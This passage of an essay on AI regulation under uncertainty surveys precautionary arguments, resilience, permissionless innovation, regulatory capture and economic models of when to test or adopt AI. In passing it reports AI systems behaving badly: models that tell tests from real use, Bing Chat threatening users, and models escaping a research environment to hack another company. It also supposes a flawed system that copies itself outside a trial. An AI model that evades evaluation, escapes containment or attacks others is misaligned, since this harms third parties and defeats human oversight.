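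When the shape of the tail is unknown, people can choose one that gives the answer they want. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions about how slowly the probabilities fall and how people value extreme losses. Fat tails are a weaker argument for a general slowdown than for measures that cap the size of a disaster, such as not letting every hospital in a country depend on the same model.

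### Will the evidence come if governments wait?

Bengio and colleagues, who worked with experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The team takes no position on which policy to adopt, but explains why the evidence is slow to arrive.

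Uncertainty may justify limits before harm is shown partly because tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so testing may miss a dangerous ability.

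Some of the uncertainty also exists because developers know things that outsiders don't, and waiting does not solve this. Developers rarely disclose what data they trained a model on, and few outsiders can afford to repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that uncertainty is a reason to act early. They were responding to politicians and researchers who wanted stronger evidence first. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and insisted that rules rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and that companies decide much of what the public learns. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for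 example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

They also point out that the law can discourage companies from producing evidence. Lawyers advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email may help the other side in a lawsuit. Liability after the fact should make companies careful, but it can also lead them to avoid recording the dangers they know about.

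Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

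This is a strong argument for the measures it covers. It also narrows the dispute, since some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise want a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which is a fair warning about motives but doesn't make a request for evidence wrong. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible for a form but less so for an independent assessment that delays a release. Process rules also can't do everything the argument from ruin requires, because a report written after a release comes too late if that release could do irreversible harm.

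### Restriction carries risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak precaution as sensible but rather obvious, and argues that the strong version forbids every option. Regulators who keep a new medicine off the market may protect some patients from side effects while others die for lack of it. Approving the medicine and withholding it both carry a risk of harm that nobody can rule out, so the strong version forbids both. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at some risks and overlook others.

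An AI rule that blocks a diagnostic tool may lead to deaths that the tool would have prevented. Rules can also move a harm instead of removing it. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies respond to AI regulation by redesigning products around its categories and shifting risky functions to places that regulators watch less closely. Paz bases this on the general theory of complex systems and doesn't measure how often it happens. The theory also gives some support to early action, because Paz expects the kind of entrenchment that Collingridge described.

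The philosopher Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein that a precaution must be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A measure is *consistent* if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. It is *efficient* if it achieves the protection at the lowest cost among consistent measures.

Suppose a government adopts the rule that it will act whenever there is a scientifically credible way an activity could kill thousands of people. Help with biological weapons meets that standard. A ban on all advanced AI would probably fail the consistency test, because giving up medical research could also credibly kill thousands. A requirement to test models for knowledge of biological weapons would pass, unless someone can describe a credible way for the testing itself to kill thousands. Steel's reply therefore answers the objection that strong precaution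 leads to paralysis, at least for targeted measures. Limits that bind only careful developers remain a hard case. Critics say these limits would let reckless developers take the lead, and whether the limits pass depends on how credible that claim is.

Martin Peterson, a Swedish philosopher, made a more formal objection in 2006. He considered rules that, roughly, require choosing whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe. He proved that such rules conflict with basic requirements of rational choice, one of which is, in essence, that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. For example, suppose one option has a 1.0001% chance of catastrophe and would otherwise cure most cancers, while another has a 1% chance and no benefits. The precautionary rule selects the second, however many people the cure would save.

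The proof is a serious problem for anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. It doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which only removes an excuse for delay, or to Buchak's rule, which lets benefits count. Peterson himself later defended precaution as a guide to what people should believe rather than what they should do. On that view, a regulator could accept that a model is dangerous on weaker evidence than a scientist would require, and then weigh the costs in the usual way.

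### Counting both errors

Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. In its weak form, the principle is that officials should fully count what society loses when a rule holds back an innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with weak precaution because both follow from a single calculation that includes the losses from false alarms and from missed harms.

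The calculation comes from signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy readings. A regulator gives each AI system a danger score and restricts it if the score is above a cutoff. In the notation used earlier, (1 − *p*)*F* is the expected cost of a false alarm and *pM* that of a missed harm. Let *R* be the first divided by the second, and let *d* measure how well the test separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and harmless systems score zero on average, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

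*x* = ln(*R*)/*d* + *d*/2.

Suppose a missed harm has twice the expected cost of a false alarm, so that *R* is one half. The results depend heavily on the quality of the test:

| | Good test (*d* = 2) | Poor test (*d* = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous systems that the regulator restricts | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Harmless systems that the regulator restricts | 26% | over 99.9% |

The poor test provides so little information that the regulator does best to restrict nearly everything. If the false alarm had twice the expected cost instead, the same test would lead the regulator to allow nearly everything. Kaivanto identifies the first result with weak precaution and the second with the weak innovation principle. Between these extremes, the regulator waits and monitors. Bad tests for dangerous abilities therefore make the decision depend almost entirely on the costs, without in themselves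 favouring either side. The model could also explain why the debate is so polarised. People who don't trust the science treat *d* as zero, so even a slight difference over costs leads them to opposite conclusions.

Strong versions of the two principles remain incompatible, because under each, one of the errors is too terrible to trade against anything else. Kaivanto admits that even the weak versions are hard to apply, since interest groups will dispute every number in the formula. General-purpose models also have so many uses that no regulator can list all the errors, let alone estimate how bad each would be.

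One useful feature of the model is that a regulator has to name a specific restriction before estimating the harm from a false alarm. An unnecessary two-week safety test mostly causes two weeks' delay, while an unnecessary ban prevents everything people would have done with the system, a loss that is far harder to estimate.

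## Why might uncertainty justify letting rules emerge?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accepted that people are bad at predicting the effects of new technology, and concluded that governments should rely less on prevention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared two ways of dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting a danger and preventing it. *Resilience* means coping with a danger nobody predicted and recovering from it. Anticipation works only against dangers people can foresee, so the worse their foresight is, the more they need resilience.

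A hospital worried about hackers who use AI could ask the government to ban models above a certain level of hacking ability. The hospital could also keep offline copies of its records and train its staff to work on paper for a week. Unlike the ban, the copies and training would also help after a failed software update or a flood.

Prevention also uses resources. Suppose officials can imagine 100 dangers from AI, of which five are real, and can afford to prevent 20. If they choose no better than chance, they will on average prevent one of the five and have less money left for coping with the other four. With good forecasts, they could prevent all five on the same budget.

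Wildavsky didn't reject anticipation altogether. His advice depended on how well people can predict a danger and how much they know about dealing with it:

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Predictable danger** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **Unpredictable danger** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

Help with making biological weapons arguably belongs in the top-left cell, because experts have described both the danger and some measures against it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Loss of control over AI is closer to the bottom-right cell. Wildavsky recommends resilience for that cell, but loss of control is the case in which recovery is least certain.

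Writing about nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people can learn by trial and error only if the errors are small and come to light quickly. Wildavsky replied that many small trials reveal small errors before they grow into large ones, and that forbidding the trials leaves the errors hidden.

An incident in July 2026 fits Wildavsky's reply fairly well. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The error was survivable, but Wildavsky's reply works only if small failures come first and have the same causes as the large ones. A system that first fails when it can already resist correction would give no warning, so Wildavsky did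 not answer the argument from ruin.

### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to distrust central control. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. No planner could gather all the facts behind their decisions in time.

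Hayek's argument about economic planning also applies to the uses of AI. Teachers notice when a tutoring program lets pupils avoid thinking, and nurses notice when a triage program misjudges elderly patients. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people use the programs, so a regulator can't collect it beforehand.

One limit of this argument is that prices don't reflect harm to people outside a transaction. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), giving factory smoke as one example. Likewise, a company that sells an unsafe model doesn't pay when someone uses it in a cyberattack on a stranger, unless a law requires it to.

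The other limit is specific to frontier AI. Knowledge about the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models is held by a few companies rather than scattered among many people, and METR could publish only a minority of the most informative evidence it saw at Anthropic. A law can give officials the access they need to these companies' laboratories. Hayek's argument is therefore a better reason to leave decisions about particular uses to people close to them than to leave frontier developers alone.

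### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has developed these ideas into a policy for AI. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues for permissionless innovation as the default, meaning that the law should allow an innovation unless it is shown to be harmful. His main reason is that engineers discover a technology's failures by using it. A rule that prevents trials also prevents this learning, and it may still miss harms that nobody foresaw.

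*Counterpoint*, a 2018 article that Thierer wrote with Andrea O'Sullivan, tries to quantify the harm from regulatory delay. In one model of driverless cars, a 5% delay led to 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400. These projections depend on how much safer the cars would be than human drivers. But they illustrate a false alarm whose victims nobody could identify, since no one knows which crashes the missing cars would have prevented.

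Thierer makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", for which he considers the strictest precautions appropriate. He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test and some police profiling may. The scope of the exception depends heavily on how "or" is read. Loss of control over AI could qualify if a harm needs only to be catastrophic or irreversible, but almost nothing under deep uncertainty can qualify if the harm must also be highly probable.

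The default also relies on forecasts more than its supporters tend to admit. O'Sullivan and Thierer wrote in 2018 that self-directing "strong" AI was still far away, and they expected the benefits of most AI applications to far outweigh the dangers. They may have been right about most applications. But when nobody can prove an application either safe or dangerous, their rule automatically lets the developer proceed, just as Blackwelder's would automatically stop the developer.

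For most problems Thierer would rely on *soft law*, meaning guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct that are not legally binding. One example, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is meant to help organisations respond to new risks as they appear. Experts can revise such a document without waiting for a legislature.

Companies can ignore soft law. Thierer responds that it works alongside lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection agencies. An injured customer can argue in court that a company that disregarded a common industry standard didn't take reasonable care, so a voluntary standard can acquire some legal force. This response is reasonable for ordinary harms, where there is someone to sue and the company can afford to pay.

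*Counterpoint* recommends keeping and expanding the immunity of intermediaries, such as social media platforms, from liability for what other people do with their services. If AI developers received similar protection, courts would have less power to correct the mistakes that permissionless innovation allows.

A lack of settled rules doesn't stop the government from intervening, either. The Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Kahn reports. That month Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised an "escalation of government intervention", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They have a point about improvised orders, because companies can't plan for them. But a government under pressure may improvise because it has no rule to apply.

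### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some of Thierer's conclusions but not his general suspicion of regulation. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. Building useful products from a new method takes longer than inventing it, and people and organisations then need years to change how they work. This delay gives societies time to notice and correct problems.

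They prefer resilience to restricting access to powerful models, for three main reasons:

- Restrictions become harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls, so governments would have to watch more and more people.
- Restrictions leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, so a failure or abuse at one of them does more damage.
- A model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The same persuasive email can serve a marketing campaign or a fraud, and the email provider is better placed to tell which.

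The third reason is convincing for email, where a provider can update its filters overnight, but less so for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even if everything goes well.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks, build technical expertise, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to help defenders, such as the people who maintain important software, adopt AI. Several of these measures are binding rules that apply before any particular harm occurs, so part of their plan is preventive regulation. They favour competition and openly available models, though they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

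Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that, in case AI turns out not to be normal, governments should choose policies that help in many possible futures and avoid drastic measures that would do damage if the fear of superintelligence were mistaken. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. That November, they and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* published a list of points on which they agreed, including that a sufficiently general AI, deployed soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should look out for any secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

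This concession matters because slow adoption offers little protection inside AI companies, which can use their own models immediately. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which is evidence that AI companies can benefit from their models while hospitals and law firms are still deciding what to buy. The estimate doesn't refute the theory of normal technology, since METR also found that models still needed human help with the most important research. But resilience elsewhere in society can't replace knowing what happens in the laboratories, as the Hugging Face incident also illustrates.

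### Rules that outlast their facts

A mistaken rule can last long after people learn it is mistaken. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. These figures suggest that officials seldom review old rules, but they don't show how many rules were obsolete, since some, such as a ban on lead paint, may need no revision.

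AI rules can become outdated quickly because they have to define something that keeps changing. A commentary in Lawfare warns that many US state and federal proposals treat AI as a static and uniform technology, so their definitions may not cover future models. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the think tank AEI, argues that the EU based its risk framework on an earlier kind of AI. In this account, the framework suited programs that find patterns in large data sets, but not language models that people can use for almost anything. AEI recommends regulating particular applications instead.

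A threshold based on computing power can quickly become outdated. Several proposals for frontier AI apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On 30 November 2026, Sacks objected that leading models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a threshold set at the frontier will be a hundredfold behind it in about three years.

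Models just above the old threshold may still be harmful. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model trained at the threshold today matches one that would have needed over 20 times as much three years ago, well beyond the frontier when lawmakers chose the number. The old rule now covers models that are far from the best but much more capable than those lawmakers had in mind. Whether this is overreach depends on whether safety should be judged by comparing these models with today's best or with the ones lawmakers had in mind.

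Postponing rules has a similar problem, because industries become entrenched too. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. That same month, the British government was assessing what losing access to frontier models would cost the country's consumers and businesses. As in Collingridge's dilemma, a government that waits for better evidence may end up regulating companies that its economy can't do without.

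Thierer answers this kind of worry by arguing that regulation raises barriers to entry, which protects the largest companies from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise fear that restricting access would concentrate power. Neither argument shows that competition alone would keep the companies small enough to be corrected.

### Does regulation protect the leaders?

Some of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for companies of every size. Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, 2% for one earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $50 million. The largest company might therefore welcome the law even if it didn't improve safety.

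Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic repeatedly. In August 2026 he said that a regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He argued that developers would have to wait for approval while Chinese competitors would not. On 30 November he applied the argument about fixed costs to Amodei's new outline for legislation. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that large laboratories could absorb such costs, but that the arrangement "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models".

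Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. In the same exchange, he compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

The details of Anthropic's proposals give this answer some support. In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a large model and little revenue would usually be exempt. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so the later version would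 exempt more companies.

Sacks was attacking later texts, so the June framework answers his criticism only to the extent that those texts keep its second condition. His position in October was also milder than the word "capture" suggests. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so the disagreement is largely about which companies the rules should cover.

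Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare most companies that adapt small models for their own purposes. LawAI, in comments on a draft report for California about frontier AI, argues that the concern that regulation will hinder innovation is weaker where a few large companies receive steady investment than where many start-ups are experimenting, as in healthcare.

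VandeHei and Allen point out, however, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. A law that exempts more small companies to avoid accusations of regulatory capture may therefore leave out more of these models.

Companies can also capture a law by making it too weak, and a bill that demands too much of start-ups can still demand too little of the company that wrote it. When a draft of Anthropic's bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

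Sacks would instead have the leading companies slow down on their own if they are worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them in September to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to drop demands for an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November outline doesn't demand such a replacement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that complying with a safety law should not protect companies from liability, and that society needs regulation "in addition to" product liability.

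Leaving AI unregulated also benefits some companies. Karpf, who distrusts Anthropic as much as Sacks does, argues that a race between a few unrestrained companies for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Amodei believes that AI concentrates power whatever the law does, because powerful models need so much computing power. He also believes that openly available models mostly shift the advantage to whoever owns the chips. If he is right, leaving AI unregulated won't keep the market open. Kahn adds that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though a restaurant is far cheaper to start than a frontier AI company.

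### Gathering evidence first

One response to uncertainty is to concentrate on reducing it. In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argue that policy should draw on evidence and help produce more of it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, making large companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and giving legal protection to outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

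This approach still involves acting now. Its measures overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues proposed while criticising calls for evidence, so the two groups disagree less about what to do now than their papers' titles suggest. Disclosure also appeals to some opponents of heavier regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine that warns of AI laws shutting out new companies, quotes the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt calling national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go".

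The approach requires a fair search for evidence. Amodei, in a passage quoted in Lawfare, says the search must be able to reveal a lack of danger as well as danger. Otherwise a government would only ever tighten its rules. Companies control much of the evidence, which creates the opposite risk that rules stay too loose, so Bommasani and co-authors want disclosure and protection for outsiders.

A harder problem is deciding when there is enough evidence to act. Without an answer, a company can always ask for one more study. In 2024, Bommasani and other researchers suggested a partial solution, a plan that lists in advance which policy should follow each finding. Like a legal duty attached to a test result, this would make it harder to change the standard of evidence later. But officials can list only findings that someone has thought of, so such a plan suits the dangers in the top row of Wildavsky's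 table but does little about those in the bottom row.

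## What do economic models say about when to act and how?

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the value of the evidence exceeds the harm from delay. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first with problems about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will value it later. People can leave a wilderness alone this year and build on it next year, but they can't do the reverse. Keeping the choice open therefore has an extra value, called *option value*, which exists only because people may learn more before they have to decide.

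In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace every unknown quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. They overlook that they will know more later and could act on that knowledge, even if the average fairly summarizes what they know today.

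### A worked example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that will bring a benefit of 10, of which 2 comes in the first year and 8 afterwards. The system has a 2% chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause an irreversible loss of 200. Releasing it now has an expected value of 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6, and never releasing it has a value of 0.

The company could instead hold the system back for a year and lose 2 units of the benefit, or run a trial with 10% of users and gain 0.2 units in that year. The value of these alternatives depends on how people would discover the flaw and how much harm a trial could do.

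Suppose that a year of laboratory tests is certain to find the flaw if it exists. There is a 98% chance that the system is safe, in which case the company releases it and earns the remaining 8. Otherwise, the company cancels the release. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × 8 = 7.84, which is more than releasing now. If the company learned nothing while it waited, a release after a year would be worth only 8 − 4 = 4. The option value is the difference, 3.84.

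*Flaws appear only in use, and harm grows with the number of users.* Suppose laboratory tests find nothing, but a trial is certain to reveal the flaw and would cause only 10% of the loss. The expected harm from the trial is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The trial is worth 0.2 − 0.4 + 7.84 = 7.64, which is more than either releasing now or waiting.

*Only use reveals whether the system is flawed, and even a trial can cause the full loss.* The flaw might, for example, let the system copy itself to computers outside the trial. The trial is then worth 0.2 − 4 + 7.84 = 4.04. Releasing now is better, because a trial would carry the full risk but bring only a small part of the first year's benefit.

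| | Release now | Wait a year, then decide | Run a trial, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting reveals the truth | 6 | **7.84** | unnecessary |
| Only use reveals it, and harm grows with use | 6 | 4 | **7.64** |
| Only use reveals it, and a trial can cause the full loss | **6** | 4 | 4.04 |

Immediate release is the best choice in the bottom row only because the loss is small enough. If the loss were above 500, releasing now would have a negative value on average, and the company should never release the system. This conclusion follows from ordinary averages, without the maximin rule or infinite harms.

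The example overstates the value of testing because it assumes that tests and trials never miss the flaw. If laboratory tests find an existing flaw with probability *r*, waiting is worth 4 + 3.84*r*. This is more than 6 only if *r* is above about 52%, so waiting for tests that miss half of all dangerous flaws would be a mistake here. Small trials can also miss the flaw. If a trial with 10% of users had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the trial would be worth about 4.2, and the company should release the system immediately instead.

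Even in theory, option value isn't always a reason to wait. Arrow, Fisher and Henry worked with simple cases such as all-or-nothing choices, and later economists found exceptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than many economists had recognised but fails if people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

A ban that officials can't easily lift also closes off a choice, just as a release does, so option value favours temporary limits over permanent ones. Option value also gives governments a reason to prepare, since evidence is useful only to a government that can interpret it and act on it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that governments should build this capacity now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

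### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the idea to a whole economy. In their model, many sectors each choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back and suffer damage indefinitely.

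People learn simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. If the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and one that is coming would take 20 years on average to appear, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain from using it is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is

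*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

- *N* and *O* are what the sector produces in a year with the new and the old technology, and *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are the rates at which the two technologies improve.
- *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, and *η* is the probability of getting stuck.
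- *δ* is the yearly damage, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology.
- *ρ* is the discount rate, the rate at which people value future output less than present output.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage it can do is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a sector that cannot stop using the technology suffers damage that grows every year. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *g*<sub>N</sub> has a present value of 1/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>), where *ρ* is the discount rate. If *ρ* is 4%, the present value is about 71 when the technology improves by 2.6% a year and 500 when it improves by 3.8%. The gain from adopting a year earlier rises much less over the same range.

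In their numerical example, full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one. By their formula, the faster technology should enter its first sectors after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner, but it should then spread more slowly.

These numbers shouldn't guide policy directly. Most of the inputs are assumptions:

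| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement of the old technology | 2% a year | Trend growth in developed economies |
| Extra improvement from the new technology | 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year | A forecast of what automation will add to US growth by 2040 |
| Discount rate | 4% | Chosen to give a risk-free interest rate of 4% |
| Probability that the technology is disastrous | 20% | Twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts |
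| Average time until a disaster, if there will be one | 20 years | Assumption |
| Probability that a sector gets stuck | 50% | Assumption |
| Yearly damage | One to five times the sector's output | Assumption |

The 60-year result also relies on a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, which makes the present value of the damage so large. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces, the main result reverses, and a faster-improving technology should spread faster. Large damage is plausible for an AI system that helps attackers shut down power grids, but less so for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

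In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption without changing which sectors go first. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date would change the order, but regulators would have to know roughly which sectors those are. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to expect this and cite the EU's list of high-risk uses, though a single general-purpose AI model can serve nearly every sector.

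### What if people learn only by using AI?

The economist Joshua Gans argues that society does not learn about AI just by waiting. In his model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. A planner chooses how much AI people adopt in the first of two periods, sees whether harm appears, and then chooses again for the second.

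Suppose that adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case the harm is 4 per period. The average net benefit in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would reject adoption. But if full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can stop if it is, there is a 70% chance of a further benefit of 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, adoption is then worth −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so trying AI is worthwhile even for someone who expects it to do more harm than good.

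This depends on being able to stop. The table shows how a planner's ability to learn changes the best level of early adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People learn by using AI** | Adopt sooner | Optimists should adopt less at first, and mild pessimists may adopt some |
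| **People learn in the laboratory** | No change | Optimists should adopt less at first, and pessimists should still stay out |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom-right cell, and the strongest case for speed belongs in the top-left. In both papers, irreversible harm is a reason for caution, so they differ mostly on how people learn.

Gans expects laboratory learning to work where a product behaves much the same in testing as in use, as many medicines and building materials do. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social network algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change how millions of people behave. Most serious risks from frontier models have elements of both. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen, but not how many people would try to use them.

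In practice, people can also learn from a limited release. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) accepts that the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse, but recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Gans's formal model supports small experiments only up to a point, because it assumes that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of people who use the system. A trial with 1% of users would then miss 99% of harmful systems. Small trials are much more attractive if the first few thousand users are enough to reveal a problem. They might be enough for bad medical advice, but not for a slow change in how pupils learn.

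Better cyber defences or support for displaced workers would make mistakes less harmful. Gans finds that such preparation also weakens the reason to adopt AI early just to learn about it, if people learn by using AI and can reverse adoption. A society that can cope with a harm has less need to know about it in advance, which is close to Wildavsky's argument for resilience.

### Required tests, and who pays

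*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2023), focuses on a company's decision whether to test at all. The previous two papers give little attention to the company making that decision. In the 2023 model, a developer first chooses how novel its system will be. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer can then release it to everyone or run a *beta test*, a limited release that measures those effects.

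The earlier example shows why liability alone may fail. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit as revenue and that laboratory tests reveal the truth. If it must pay for all the harm, releasing now is worth 6 to the developer and waiting is worth 7.84, so it waits, which is also the better choice for society. Now suppose it can't pay more than its revenue of 10. Its expected payment falls from 4 to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so releasing now is worth 9.8 and it no longer waits.

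According to the 2023 paper, requiring approval before release isn't enough either. A regulator can block systems that turn out to be harmful, but the developer still bears too little of the risk when it chooses what to build, so it builds something too novel. The paper recommends combining required tests with liability. The developer then can't release an untested system. If the test reveals a serious harm, the developer gains nothing by releasing the system, because compensation would take all its revenue. This policy comes close to the best possible outcome if tests are short compared with the time people will use the system.

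In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow the developer and society to disagree about the risk. They conclude instead that liability works badly when the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes that the chance of a flaw is 0.1% instead of 2%. Even if it could pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay only 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. Releasing immediately would again look worth 9.8 to the developer, so optimism has the same effect as being unable to pay.

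A tax charged before release could correct for this, but the right tax depends on what the developer believes. A developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. In the new version, the best policy is therefore a required trial followed by a decision from the regulator, who doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. The regulator first chooses between a full release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve the system or have it withdrawn.

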